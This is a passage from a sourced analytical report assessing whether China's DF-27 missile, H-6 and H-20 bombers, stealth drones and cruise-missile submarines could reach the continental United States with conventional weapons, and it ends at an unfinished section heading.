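Nobody outside government knows how many DF-27s China has. The leaked assessment referred to limited numbers in 2022, and the Department of War gives no figure in its table. Even if a DF-27 brigade were confirmed, its number of launchers would be uncertain. According to Kristensen and colleagues, a Chinese ICBM brigade has six to 12 launchers, whereas about 300 DF-26 launchers are spread over eight brigades, or nearly 40 each. The DF-27's range is between those of the two classes, so one brigade could plausibly have anywhere from half a dozen launchers to a few dozen. Launchers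 can also fire more than once if they have spare missiles.

Korda notes that the missile locations in the Pentagon's 2025 report date from April 2024. The report's maps would miss any unit that moved or received a new missile after that, so they do not settle which missiles are at which bases.

There is also no public record of a full-range DF-27 test. The only test distance made public is 2,100 km, from February 2023, about a quarter of the stated maximum. The longest straight line inside China, from the eastern tip to the western border, is roughly 4,900 km, so a normal flight over Chinese territory could not demonstrate even the low end of the stated range, 5,000 km. China could fire the missile more steeply and calculate its range from the height it reached, but this would be a poor test of a glide vehicle, which spends much of its flight in the atmosphere.

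China has recently tested its nuclear missiles over the ocean. It tested a DF-31B in 2024, and in July 2026 it fired what was probably a JL-2, the JL-3's predecessor, more than 7,200 km into the Pacific. A similar DF-27 flight would be hard to hide and would be the best public evidence that the 8,000 km range figure is accurate.

The DF-27's warhead weight and accuracy are also unclear, though a conventional weapon's effectiveness depends on both. A heavier payload also shortens a missile's range, as Kristensen and colleagues note in discussing the DF-31A. The Pentagon doesn't explain the difference between the DF-27's two range figures. They might describe a heavy payload and a light one, or the anti-ship and land-attack versions. If the difference is due to payload, the longer-range version carries the smaller warhead.

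### A conventional missile with a longer range

The Pentagon's 2023 annual report on China's military warned that China might be exploring conventional missile systems of intercontinental range, which would be more capable than the DF-27, according to *China May Acquire Conventionally Armed ICBMs*, an article by the American defence news site TWZ. A senior defence official told reporters that such weapons would let the Rocket Force threaten the continental United States, Hawaii and Alaska with conventional warheads for the first time.

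The official's main argument was that China's conventional missiles had grown steadily in range, so an ICBM would be the next step. TWZ adds a military reason. With such a missile, China could threaten air bases, ports and command centres across the United States without crossing the nuclear threshold, and might hope that this would deter conventional strikes on its own territory.

A 2004 PLA text on missile campaigns had already proposed a "long-range warning strike" on the "Powerful Enemy", meaning the United States, using long-range or intercontinental missiles with conventional warheads. The strike would aim to weaken the enemy's will and make it limit its intervention. The text may describe a weapon the PLA wanted rather than one it had. An article in *The Diplomat* brought the passage to wider notice in 2021, but called the evidence for a conventional role for China's ICBMs "entirely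 circumstantial".

The 2023 warning may partly have been an early description of the DF-27, which is now the conventional ICBM that the official predicted from the trend. But the Pentagon was already tracking the DF-27 by name in 2023 and gave it a range of 5,000 to 8,000 km. Even 8,000 km covers only a corner of the continental United States, and the official described something that could threaten the continental United States in general.

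No later public evidence shows that China has built such a missile. The DF-27 has the longest range in the Department of War's 2025 table of conventional weapons. Kristensen and colleagues treat the DF-5, DF-31 and DF-41 as nuclear and list the DF-61's payload as unknown, without suggesting that it is conventional. Guillot mentioned only Alaska. The Pentagon may still hold its 2023 concern, since the 2025 report leaves out old judgements without retracting them, but it has not publicly added any support for that concern.

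TWZ raises two more exotic possibilities. One is a nuclear-powered cruise missile with a conventional warhead, though it offers no evidence of a Chinese one. The other is a fractional orbital bombardment system, which sends a weapon into orbit and brings it down before it completes a full circuit of the Earth. China tested such a system in July 2021, and the glide vehicle it carried travelled about 40,000 km in more than 100 minutes and came close to its target. The system has enough range to reach the continental United States and could in principle carry a conventional warhead. But the Pentagon describes it as a nuclear delivery system, and a rocket of that size would be an expensive way to deliver one conventional warhead.

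China could probably adapt its DF-31 and DF-41 missiles, which already have the range, instead of developing a new rocket. It would have to design a conventional warhead for them and make it accurate enough to be useful. Outsiders might not notice the change, since a missile in a closed canister looks the same whatever it carries. The United States once planned to put conventional warheads on its submarine-launched Trident missiles, but Congress cancelled the project for fear that an adversary would mistake a launch for a nuclear one. China would face the same danger. It would also use up missiles it still needs for its unfilled nuclear silos.

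### What the 16,000 missiles are

The U.S. Intelligence Community estimates that the missile threat to the homeland will grow from more than 3,000 missiles to more than 16,000 by 2035. The total includes both nuclear and conventional missiles from five countries (China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and Pakistan). The assessment does not break it down by country, warhead or type of missile, so the total can make China's conventional reach look far larger than it is.

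The current total of more than 3,000 is a different count from General Adams's figures for the Rocket Force, which happen to add up to about 3,150 ballistic missiles. His figures cover only one branch of China's forces, and most of those missiles cannot reach any American state. China's roughly 400 ICBMs and 72 submarine-launched missiles make up less than a sixth of the current total, and nearly all of them are nuclear.

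The forecast also doesn't show how many DF-27s to expect. The forecast total could grow more than fivefold because China builds many more DF-27s, because Russia and China buy large numbers of cruise missiles, or both. The countries included in the total are also at very different stages. U.S. Intelligence Community analysts say North Korea has already tested ICBMs that can reach the entire U.S. homeland. Iran had developed only space rockets, from which it could build a usable ICBM by 2035 if it chose to.

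American forecasts of China's nuclear arsenal have been both too high and too low. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020. In 2020 the Pentagon put the stockpile in the low 200s and expected it to double within a decade, but by 2024 it had roughly tripled.

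## Chinese bombers: the H-6 in service and the H-20 in development

China's bombers cannot strike the 48 contiguous states from Chinese airfields. The H-6, the only bomber China has in service, can barely reach Anchorage from northeastern China even with its longest-range missile, and Seattle is 2,200 km beyond its limit. *China “Just Not There Yet” On H-20 Stealth Bomber* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) quotes General Stephen Davis, who commands the American bomber force, as calling China "a regional bomber force at best".

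Seattle would be within range of an H-6 flying from a Russian airfield on the Bering Sea, and Chinese bombers have probably used such an airfield at least once. The H-20 stealth bomber, which is still in development, would fly farther, but nobody outside China has publicly confirmed seeing one.

### The H-6 and its versions

The H-6 began as a licensed copy of the Tu-16, a twin-engined Soviet jet bomber of the early 1950s. China signed the licence in 1957, and the first H-6 built entirely in China flew in 1968. The early aircraft dropped bombs, including nuclear bombs in nine Chinese tests. Later versions have new engines, electronics and noses. They rely on missiles because a large aircraft without stealth would be unlikely to survive flying over a well-defended target.

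Three versions matter here.

| Version | Main weapons | Can refuel in the air | Nuclear role |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-6K | Cruise missiles for land targets, anti-ship missiles | No | None in the Nuclear Notebook's table |
| H-6J | Anti-ship missiles | No | None in the Nuclear Notebook's table |
| H-6N | One large ballistic missile under the fuselage | Yes | About 20 aircraft |

The H-6K, which first flew in 2007, is the main conventional version. It has more efficient Russian-designed engines and can carry seven missiles, according to Air University, compared with two for the older H-6M. The H-6J is its maritime counterpart.

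The H-6N has a refuelling probe above its nose and a reshaped belly that holds one very large missile. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) lists 20 H-6Ns, in service since 2020, with 20 nuclear warheads. Trevithick and Altman call the H-6N "one of" the H-6 types that can refuel in flight, but name no others.

Estimates of the total fleet vary widely. The Washington Times (2025) cites 2023 assessments that put it at around 150 aircraft and project about 250 by 2035. More recent counts are already close to 250. The total makes little difference to the threat against the 48 contiguous states, because bombers that cannot get within range do not add to it.

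### How far the H-6 can reach

In its 2025 table, the Department of War bases the H-6's total reach of 4,000 to 5,500 km against land targets on two weapons, the CJ-20 cruise missile and the YJ-21 ballistic missile. Subtracting the 3,500 km radius leaves 500 to 2,000 km for the missile:

3,500 + 500 = 4,000 km

3,500 + 2,000 = 5,500 km

The table doesn't show which figure belongs to which missile. The higher one is probably the CJ-20's, because the same table gives the related ground-launched CJ-10 a range of 1,500 to 2,000 km. The table also includes the YJ-21, but the department elsewhere describes it as an anti-ship missile, so its usefulness against land targets is uncertain.

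The stated radius may be too high. The department's row for the H-6 with anti-ship missiles starts at 3,100 km, which is less than the bomber's stated radius even before adding the missile's range. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also lists the H-6N at "3,100+" km. With a radius of 3,100 km, the longest total reach would be 5,100 km.

The table below gives great-circle distances from two Chinese cities and from Anadyr, a Russian town near the Bering Sea. Distances of 5,500 km or less are in bold. Abilene, Texas, and northern Virginia both have large data centres.

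| From | Nome, Alaska | Anchorage, Alaska | Seattle | Abilene | Northern Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbin, northeastern China | **4,500** | **5,400** | 7,700 | 10,100 | 10,300 |
| Nanjing, eastern China | 6,200 | 7,000 | 9,300 | 11,800 | 11,900 |
| Anadyr, Russia | **800** | **1,700** | **4,000** | 6,400 | 6,800 |

If China moved bombers to Harbin, in the northeast, Anchorage would be only 100 km inside the 5,500 km limit, and it would be out of range if the radius is really 3,100 km. But the H-6's usual bases are in central, eastern and southern China. From Nanjing, which is near one of those bases, the only part of Alaska within 5,500 km is the western end of the Aleutian Islands. Hawaii is out of range from anywhere in China.

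These figures assume that the bomber returns to base. A bomber that didn't have to return could in theory fly about 7,000 km before firing its missiles, for a total reach of 9,000 km. From Harbin, that would be enough to hit Seattle but not Abilene or northern Virginia. There is no public evidence that China plans such missions, and on each one it would lose a bomber and a trained crew to deliver a few conventional missiles.

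### What refuelling would add

To fire a missile with a 2,000 km range at Seattle, a bomber from Harbin would have to make an 11,400 km round trip, and tankers would have to supply fuel for 4,400 km of it, or nearly two fifths. A strike on northern Virginia would require a 16,600 km round trip, with tankers supplying fuel for more than half.

The tanker's position matters as much as the amount of fuel, because a bomber can take on only as much fuel as it has burned. A bomber that refuelled only once, on the way to Seattle, would have to meet the tanker at least 4,400 km from Harbin, about the distance from Harbin to Nome, Alaska. Refuelling once in each direction would let the tankers stay closer to China but would require more of them. The direct route also crosses the Russian Far East, so China would need Russia's permission or a longer route.

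A single refuelling can double a bomber's operational radius only if the tanker meets it at the farthest point of its flight. For an H-6N, that point would be 7,000 km from home, and the tanker would also have to fly back. Chinese state media make refuelling sound simpler. In June 2026 an official video showed a YU-20, a tanker from the family other sources call the YY-20, refuelling an H-6N. *Official PLA Y-20 promo video debuts rare footage of H-6N aerial refueling* (Liang, 2026) relays the video's claim that the tanker can double an aircraft's operational radius or extend it further.

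The video confirms that the H-6N and the new tanker can work together, but it gives little evidence of how often crews practise or how well they perform in bad weather or at night. Aerial refuelling is dangerous even in training. In September 2021 an H-6N crashed in Shaanxi province, killing its crew, and the China Aviation Museum says the aircraft went out of control while refuelling.

China would also have to take these bombers from its nuclear force, since the Nuclear Notebook assigns a warhead to each H-6N.

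### The H-6N's ballistic missile

The most ambitious claims about the H-6's reach concern the large missile carried by the H-6N, which China displayed at the September 2025 parade as the JL-1 (Jinglei-1). It is unrelated to the submarine-launched JL-2 and JL-3, whose initials stand for a different name. The Star's *Will the JL-1 missile be China’s final word on airborne nuclear deterrence?* (2025) cites Chinese state media as giving the missile a range of up to 8,000 km. Added to the bomber's radius, that would total 11,500 km and put nearly all of the 48 states within reach of an H-6N flying from Harbin.

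There are good reasons to doubt this figure. The Washington Times gives the H-6N's ballistic missile a range of 1,864 miles (3,000 km), and the Department of War calls it a "theater" weapon, for use within a region. It would also be surprising if a missile small enough to hang under an H-6 flew as far as the truck-launched DF-27. The figure in Chinese media may be the combined reach of the bomber and missile, though The Star presents it as the range of the missile alone.

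The Washington Times calculates a reach of 5,592 miles (9,000 km) by adding the missile's range to the bomber's full range of 6,000 km. As with the one-way missions above, this leaves no fuel for the return. Using the bomber's radius of 3,500 km instead gives a total of about 6,500 km, which would cover most of Alaska from Harbin but fall 1,200 km short of Seattle.

It is also unclear whether the missile has a conventional version. In August 2026 a Chinese military documentary showed two J-20 stealth fighters escorting an H-6N with a large missile under its belly. Liang (2026), in *PLA documentary debuts H-6N bomber carrying single large missile*, quotes an expert who thought it could hit ships or ground targets. The Aviationist (2026) wrote that the weapon was apparently the JL-1 and inferred a nuclear role from the aircraft carrying it. The article did not establish whether the JL-1 is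 the same as an earlier missile, the CH-AS-X-13, which some analysts had taken for an air-launched version of the DF-21D anti-ship missile. Kristensen and colleagues write only that the bomber's missile "might" have nuclear capability.

A conventional version is therefore plausible, but the Department of War's table of conventional weapons doesn't include one. On current evidence, 5,500 km is still the best figure for the H-6's conventional reach.

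### The July 2024 patrol near Alaska

Chinese bombers have flown near the United States at least once. On 24 July 2024, Alaskan time, two Chinese H-6Ks and two Russian Tu-95s flew together over the Bering Sea and entered the Alaska air defence identification zone. Such a zone extends well beyond a country's airspace, and the country asks approaching aircraft to identify themselves there. American and Canadian fighters intercepted the bombers, which stayed in international airspace.

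This was the eighth joint bomber patrol the two countries had flown since 2019. According to the Department of War, it was the first over the Bering Sea and the first to enter the Alaskan zone. The department interprets China's patrols near American and allied territory that year as a way to expand its presence there and signal that it could counterbalance the United States.

TWZ's *China's H-20 Stealth Bomber Unlikely To 'Debut' Until 2030s* concludes that the Chinese aircraft on the patrol probably flew from Russian bases, since the H-6K has limited range and cannot refuel in the air. The distances support this. The middle of the Bering Sea is about 3,900 km from Harbin, beyond the bomber's radius, and much farther from the H-6's usual bases. It is only about 3,200 km from China's extreme eastern tip, so a flight from Chinese soil was not strictly impossible, but it would have left little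 fuel for flying alongside the Russians.

Trevithick and Altman note that Chinese bombers have previously used Russian bases for joint patrols. The aircraft could have taken off from Russia, landed there afterwards, or both. Anadyr is a natural candidate because it has a large airfield in the right place, but neither TWZ nor the Department of War names it. The bombers probably used a Russian airfield, but it is less certain that they used Anadyr.

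The ninth joint patrol, in November 2024, took place over the seas around Japan and was the first in which China sent the nuclear-capable H-6N. Baev (2026) dates the latest patrol to December 2025, and says the patrols usually involve two pairs of bombers and are sometimes deliberately provocative.

These flights show that Chinese crews can operate far from home with Russian help. They are poor evidence that the bombers could carry out an attack, because a few aircraft flying in peacetime, with a friendly airfield nearby, face almost none of the difficulties of a wartime mission. American and Canadian forces also detected the 2024 patrol and sent fighters to meet it as it entered the zone.

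### If China could fly from Anadyr

If Russia let China launch an attack from Anadyr, an H-6K could reach Seattle, about 4,000 km away, with a missile and return without refuelling. At the maximum total reach of 5,500 km, the West Coast would be in range as far south as Los Angeles, about 5,400 km away.

Most of the country would still be out of range. Abilene, at 6,400 km, is 900 km beyond the limit, and northern Virginia, at 6,800 km, is 1,300 km beyond. Refuelling in flight could add the needed range, but the H-6K cannot do this, so China would again have to use its small force of H-6Ns.

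The greater obstacle is political, because allowing the attack would bring Russia into a war against the United States and make Anadyr a target. The Department of War says the two countries distrust each other and remain unwilling to form an alliance with mutual security guarantees. China has supplied components and economic support for Russia's war in Ukraine but has withheld lethal aid. It would be a large step for Russia to take greater risks for China than China has taken for it. Russia might do so if it were already at war with the United States, but the United States would then be watching Russian airfields closely.

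China would also have to bring bombers, missiles and ground crews to Anadyr, 3,700 km from Harbin, and American satellites might see them arrive. The airfield is only 800 km from Nome, which makes it useful to China but also exposes it to American aircraft. The bombers would then have to fly past Alaska, where the United States keeps fighters ready to intercept them.

Anadyr matters mainly because it shows that China's reach is not fixed. China could threaten Seattle with bombers it already has if Russia let them fly from Anadyr, but would otherwise need a different aircraft or much more refuelling.

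### The H-20

China is developing the H-20, a stealth bomber, to overcome the limits of the H-6. Most analysts expect the H-20 to be a flying wing like the American B-2, with no separate body or tail, a shape that helps it avoid radar. Work on the project probably began in the early 2000s. According to Air University, General Ma Xiaotian, then head of China's air force, announced in September 2016 that China was developing a new long-range bomber.

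Public figures for the H-20 are estimates. TWZ cites a range of about 8,000 km from earlier accounts and more than 10,000 km from the Pentagon's 2024 report on China's military. The usual payload estimate is up to ten tonnes, including cruise missiles for land and sea targets. The Pentagon expects the aircraft to carry both nuclear and conventional weapons.

The table below takes half the reported range as the radius, which is slightly generous, and adds a 2,000 km missile.

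| Aircraft | Reported range (km) | Radius (km) | Total reach (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-6K or H-6N | not used | 3,500 | 5,500 |
| H-20, earlier reports | 8,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| H-20, Pentagon in 2024 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 |

Even with a range of 7,000 km, an H-20 flying from Harbin would fall 700 km short of Seattle without refuelling. A Pentagon report similarly says the bomber's range would let China cover the second island chain and part of the western Pacific, and that refuelling could extend that range "to cover the globe".

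With tankers, the H-20 would be a clear improvement over the H-6. To strike Seattle from Harbin, it would need extra fuel for only about 1,400 km, compared with 4,400 km for the H-6. To strike northern Virginia, it would still need extra fuel for 6,600 km, about two fifths of the flight. A longer-range missile would reduce these amounts, as would a greater aircraft range than the table assumes, which the estimate of "more than 10,000 km" allows. Still, the H-20 would threaten the northwest long before it could easily threaten Texas or Virginia.

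### When it might appear

NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, found that rumours of the H-20's first flight had circulated almost every year for at least five years and that none had proved true. It concluded that technical problems were delaying the project. In March 2024 Wang Wei, deputy commander of China's air force, told a Hong Kong newspaper that the bomber was "coming soon" and that there was no bottleneck.

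In April 2024 an American intelligence official told reporters that the H-20 was "not really" a concern, that its designers had run into many engineering problems, and that it was probably nowhere near as good as American stealth aircraft. The Pentagon's report that December said the bomber "may debut sometime in the next decade". TWZ takes this to mean the 2030s, but points out that "debut" could refer to a first public appearance or to entry into service. Those two events could easily be several years apart.

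The Pentagon's 2025 report doesn't mention the H-20. This is only weak evidence of a cancellation or a new delay, because the report also leaves out much other information that is still accurate. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists still lists the aircraft in its 2026 table, with 2030 in brackets as the date and question marks for its range and weapons.

The public evidence from 2026 mostly suggests that the H-20 is not close to being ready. In February, Trevithick and Altman wrote that official hints about it had largely stopped, even as China revealed new fighters and drones. General Davis told them that China was pursuing long-range strike "aggressively" but was "just not there yet". Frank Kendall, who led the US Department of the Air Force until January 2025, gave no date for the bomber in *How China's Stealth Technology Stacks Up* (Altman, 2026), published on 3 December, and said he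 had not seen any intelligence since leaving office.

The Zhuhai airshow, China's largest, opens on 7 December 2026. *China's J-20A stealth fighter to make first airshow performance* (Li, 2026) names aircraft for the flying displays that include fighters, a transport and a tanker, but no bomber. The air force plans to show 33 types of equipment in all, so a bomber could still appear.

China could have an H-20 prototype that nobody has photographed, but commercial satellites found its other large stealth aircraft at a test base in 2025. A long flight-test programme for the H-20 would also be hard to hide, so the bomber is unlikely to be close to service.

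### What a finished H-20 would still need

After unveiling the H-20, China would probably still need years to field a working intercontinental bomber force. The American B-2 first flew in 1989 and became operational in 1997. If the H-20 first flew in 2027 and took as long, it would enter service around 2035. China might move faster, since it has had decades to study the B-2 and now builds other stealth aircraft in quantity.

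China would then need to build the H-20 in useful numbers. Some bombers are always in maintenance and others are training crews, so a first batch of ten might leave only a few available for missions on a given day. China would also want them for targets much closer to home. TWZ lists Guam, Hawaii and parts of the continental United States as places an H-20 could threaten. In a war over Taiwan, China would probably give priority to the bases on Guam.

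Tankers would limit the force further, because China has few of them and they are large aircraft without stealth. Even if a stealth bomber avoided radar, an American patrol could find the tanker waiting for it over the North Pacific and realize that a mission was under way.

Training may take the longest. TWZ notes that the PLA has limited experience of very long flights, and that its H-6 patrols with Russia seem partly intended to give it more. Crews would have to learn to refuel at night without giving away their position, and to fly for most of a day before firing. Planners would have to coordinate bombers, tankers and satellites thousands of kilometres from China. The same intelligence official who dismissed the H-20 said that nobody now serving in the PLA has fought a war. He also warned against relying on this inexperience, because the United States would find out whether it mattered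 only after fighting had started.

### Large stealth drones

China is also testing two very large stealth drones that outsiders call the WZ-X and the GJ-X. A satellite photographed both on the apron at Malan, a test base in Xinjiang, on 26 March 2026, according to TWZ's *China's Massive Stealth Flying Wings Spotted Together At Secretive Test Base* (2026). Only the WZ-X has a published estimate of intercontinental range. Kadidal's *China's tailless WZ-X UAV conducts flight trials* puts its wingspan at 52 to 53 metres, about the same as the B-2's.

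The range estimate comes from Andreas Rupprecht, a specialist in Chinese military aircraft. He thinks the WZ-X could fly more than 12,000 miles (19,300 km) and cruise at an altitude of 18 to 20 km. If so, it could fly the 10,300 km from Harbin to northern Virginia but would fall about 1,300 km short on the return flight. Newdick and Rogoway (2026), in *China's Huge WZ-X Stealth Drone's Strange Wing Configuration Confirmed*, call his figures unconfirmed. Rupprecht had little more than photographs to work from, so the true range could be very different.

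Newdick and Rogoway think the WZ-X's most likely job is reconnaissance, though they do not rule out strikes. Its long, narrow outer wings suit an aircraft that flies high for many hours, and weapons would add weight and reduce its range. Kendall also suggested reconnaissance, with perhaps some ability to strike "for very specific missions", and told Altman that he was "a little mystified" about why China wanted such aircraft.

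As a reconnaissance aircraft, the WZ-X could help other weapons by finding ships and aircraft far out in the Pacific. It would be less useful for attacking a data centre, which doesn't move and can already be photographed by satellite. No public evidence shows the drone carrying a weapon, so for now it adds nothing to China's ability to strike the 48 states.

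## Cruise missiles fired from submarines and ships

A cruise missile that can't cross the Pacific by itself could still fly far into the American interior if a submarine or ship fired it from off the coast. China has launched at least six nuclear-powered submarines with tubes for such missiles. But to attack from there, the submarines would have to cross an ocean that the United States watches closely, probably during a war in which China also needed them near Taiwan.

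### How far inland a cruise missile could fly

The Department of War's 2025 table of conventional weapons lists no land-attack missile for ships or submarines, so the range of a naval version has to be inferred from that of the ground-launched CJ-10, which is 1,500 to 2,000 km.

If that inference is right, Denver, about 1,300 km from Los Angeles, would be within range of a missile fired just off southern California. The point in the 48 states farthest from the sea, in South Dakota, is roughly 1,650 km from the nearest coast, so a missile with a range of 2,000 km could reach anywhere in those states from at least one coast. Missiles fired from 500 km offshore could fly only 1,000 to 1,500 km inland.

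Missiles of this range could not reach Northern Virginia from the Pacific, because it is about 3,700 km from Los Angeles. To threaten the eastern states, a Chinese submarine would have to enter the Atlantic, either through the Arctic or around the southern end of Africa or South America. In *Testimony of RADM Mike Brookes* (2026), the head of American naval intelligence says routine Chinese submarine deployments are likely by 2040 in the Arctic approaches and "possibly" in the Atlantic.

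### The submarines

The Type 093B, which American officials call the Shang III, is China's most capable attack submarine in service. Brookes says it has 24 vertical launch cells for anti-ship and land-attack cruise missiles, and that China has launched at least six of an expected eight boats since 2022. He counts only "at least two" guided-missile submarines in the current fleet, probably because newly launched submarines still need fitting out and sea trials.

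Outside counts have risen at about the same pace. The Pentagon's 2023 report counted two launches by January 2023, as cited in The Washington Times (2024). A year later the Pentagon counted four, according to Erickson's *Department of Defense Just Released 2024 China Military Power Report* (2024). Naval News' *Chinese Naval Developments 2024 In Review* (2025) put the total at four or, more likely, six by early 2025.

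The existence of the launch tubes is well established. Reuters published satellite evidence of a modified submarine in May 2022, and the Pentagon identified the class as a guided-missile submarine the next year, according to The Jakarta Post's *China chases US and Russia guided missile submarine capabilities with new vessels* (2023). Tom Shugart, a former American submariner, drew attention to a later satellite image that shows one of the boats in the shipyard with its missile hatches open, according to The EurAsian Times' *Type 093B*.

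It is less certain whether the tubes hold land-attack missiles. The Pentagon wrote in 2023 that the submarine could attack land targets clandestinely "if equipped" with the right missiles, and in 2024 that the boats "may have" them. The commander of the US submarine force was more definite in March 2026, writing in *Preserving America's Undersea Advantage in the Indo-Pacific* (Seif, 2026) that the Type 093B and its successor can fire a "significant salvo" of long-range land-attack missiles while submerged. That same month, General Guillot still described the threat to North America from such missiles as a future one.

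These statements are compatible if the submarine can fire land-attack missiles but does not yet patrol within their range of North America. How much it could strike also depends on the missile, which may be a naval CJ-10 or the YJ-18. The YJ-18 can attack ships and land targets but has a published range of only about 540 km, so a submarine armed with it could threaten coastal cities but little of the interior.

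The successor, the Type 095, may already be in the water. In February 2026, Naval News reported a new submarine in a flooded dock at Huludao, the northeastern shipyard that builds China's nuclear submarines (*First Chinese Type 09V Nuclear Powered Attack Submarine Appears At Bohai*, 2026). Rahmat measured it at about 110 metres long and 12 metres wide (*China begins outfitting first Type 095 nuclear attack submarine*, 2026). Defense News estimated its submerged displacement at 9,000 to 10,000 tons and described it as only partly built (*China's new nuclear submarine breaks cover amid shipbuilding spree*, 2026), while Sutton treated it as launched (*China Type 095 Submarine Launched*).

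The identification became less certain a few months later. Naval News' *New Mystery Submarine Signals China's Rapid Undersea Expansion* described a second new type in Shanghai, about 120 metres long but narrower. Sutton's *Chinese Small Sail Sub* reported that China had launched two boats of that type within a month, and now called the February boat only the "presumed" Type 095. Overhead photographs can show a hull's dimensions but not its official name or its weapons. Brookes expects the Type 095 to enter service between the late 2020s and the 2030s, so it adds nothing to China's reach today.

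### Destroyers and cruisers

China's large surface warships have far more launch cells than its submarines. The table sets them beside the two submarine types.

| Vessel | Launch cells | Number | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 093B submarine | 24 | At least 6 launched, 8 expected | Which land-attack missile it carries, if any |
| Type 095 submarine | Not public | Probably 1 launched | Its identity and weapons |
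| Type 055 cruiser | 112 | 8 complete and 2 being outfitted in mid-2024 | How many cells would hold land-attack missiles |
| Type 052D destroyer | 64 | Up to 10 of the newest version under construction or on trial in mid-2024 | The same |

The ship numbers come from Pentagon text that the naval blogger cdrsalamander reprints in *The 2024 China Military Power Report*. The Pentagon forecast in 2023 that China's navy would soon be able to strike land targets from both submarines and surface ships. A year later, War on the Rocks still described land-attack missiles on the Type 093B submarine as a possibility and expected them to spread to major warships. Naval News' *Container Ship Turned Missile Battery Spotted in China* describes the CJ-10 land-attack missile as already in use on ships.

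A destroyer is a poor way to threaten California. Its launch cells must also hold air-defence, anti-ship and anti-submarine missiles, which leaves fewer for land-attack missiles. It burns oil, so it would need one of China's few large supply ships for the crossing. Satellites and patrol aircraft could follow it across the Pacific, and in a war American forces would try to sink it long before it came within range. The case for a sea-based threat therefore depends mainly on submarines.

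### The obstacles to a submarine strike

A submarine would need about 11 days at 20 knots (37 km/h) to cover the roughly 10,000 km to California, or more than three weeks at 10 knots. Only a nuclear submarine can stay submerged the whole way, and over 50 of China's 60 or more submarines are diesel-electric. According to Brookes, China has six nuclear attack submarines and at least two with guided missiles.

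Going faster shortens a submarine's voyage but makes it noisier, and other navies find submarines mainly by their noise. To reduce noise, the Type 093B has a ducted propulsor, which encloses the blades. Rahmat (2026), in *Satellite image confirms pumpjet propulsion on China's Type 095 SSN*, reports a similar device on the new Type 095. Sutton writes that analysts have long placed Chinese submarines decades behind American and Russian ones. He thinks this is still true in some respects, but that the overall gap is now much smaller. The fittings and photographs don't show how loud these submarines are at sea, and navies keep those measurements secret.

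A submarine bound for the open Pacific also has to leave port and pass through the island chain off China's coast. According to Brookes, PLA academics worry that American surveillance is likely to detect a submarine as it leaves port. Seif explains that submarines are easier to detect in narrow passages because their routes are predictable and the shape of the seabed can help fixed sensors. He is describing the danger that China's sensors pose to American submarines, but the same geography also exposes Chinese submarines on their way out. Beyond the islands, the United States has decades of experience with seabed listening arrays, patrol aircraft and submarines that follow other submarines.

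China's plans for its nuclear missile submarines suggest that it takes this danger seriously. Brookes notes that longer-range missiles let those submarines stay in protected waters and avoid "vulnerable transits through detection zones". A cruise-missile submarine can't strike the continental United States from those waters, because its missiles reach only a fifth of the way across the ocean.

If a Type 093B did arrive, it would have at most 24 missiles in its vertical cells. The US Navy converted four Ohio-class submarines to carry up to 154 cruise missiles each. The eight expected Type 093Bs would have 192 cells in total, but navies can usually keep only about a third of their submarines deployed. Two or three boats would have 48 to 72 cells, and some would probably hold anti-ship missiles.

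The submarine could not reload nearby, because crews normally load vertical tubes with a crane in port and China has no base in the Americas. It would have to go home before it could fire again, and the round trip would take at least three weeks even at 20 knots. Firing would also reveal roughly where it was. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that limited overseas bases and weak logistics would make it hard for China to sustain operations in distant seas. It also calls undersea warfare an "Achilles' heel" for China's navy, although its explanation is more about the navy's slowness in learning to hunt other submarines than about the quality of China's own.

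The last obstacle is that China would want these submarines for other missions. According to Brookes, the defensive purposes of China's undersea forces include controlling the near seas and protecting nuclear missile submarines, and the offensive ones include attacking shipping lanes and high-value targets. The Washington Times reports that China probably already uses its older Type 093s to guard the missile submarines. In a war over Taiwan, a Type 093B could threaten American carriers and the bases on Guam. Sending it to California would take it out of that fight for weeks to fire one salvo of at most two dozen missiles.

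China might still think it worth sending one submarine. The United States would have to assign ships, aircraft and submarines to find it, and those forces would then be unavailable in the western Pacific. A strike on the mainland might also have a political effect out of proportion to the damage. But a campaign against many well-separated targets would need most of the submarine force, which would be harder to justify.

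### Are Chinese submarines patrolling near the United States?

In their testimony to a congressional commission on China in March 2026, neither Brookes nor Seif mentioned a Chinese submarine patrol near the American coast. They described the danger mainly as one to American forces in the Indo-Pacific. Brookes forecast that deployments to more distant waters would be routine by 2040, which suggests that they are not routine now.

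The lack of a public record is weak evidence that no such patrol has happened. Navies seldom announce that they have found a foreign submarine, because doing so reveals how well they can detect submarines. A single patrol could also have gone undetected by the United States.

In October 2024, Chinese and Russian coast guard ships made their first joint patrol in the Bering Sea, near the Alaskan coast, according to the Department of War. They had exercised together near Vladivostok in September and then sailed into the North Pacific. Such voyages give Chinese crews experience in northern waters, but coast guard ships don't carry long-range missiles, and the Bering Sea is far from the contiguous 48 states.

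### A larger fleet by the 2030s

The shortage of nuclear submarines should ease. Brookes says China used to build less than one nuclear submarine a year and has since more than doubled its submarine production capacity. He projects a fleet of about 70 submarines of all kinds by 2027 and as many as 80 by 2035, about half of them nuclear-powered. That would nearly triple the current nuclear fleet of about 14. He also expects China to put longer-range and possibly hypersonic land-attack missiles on submarines, and to design the new boats for a lasting presence beyond the first island chain.

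Some of the new boats would not be suited to a voyage to California. The Type 041, or Zhou class, is a small, low-powered nuclear submarine that Brookes thinks China may use for regional patrols. The first one sank beside its pier while preparing for sea trials, and the Department of War suggests that corruption in procurement may have contributed. China is also trying stranger designs, and Sutton (2026), in *China's New Trimaran Submarine*, describes a three-hulled vessel with 16 missiles as the oddest.

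With 40 nuclear submarines, China would still need some to guard its missile submarines and prepare for a war over Taiwan, but it could more easily spare two or three for the eastern Pacific. If the new boats are also much quieter, the submarine threat to the West Coast could be considerably greater in the 2030s than it is now.

### Missiles in shipping containers

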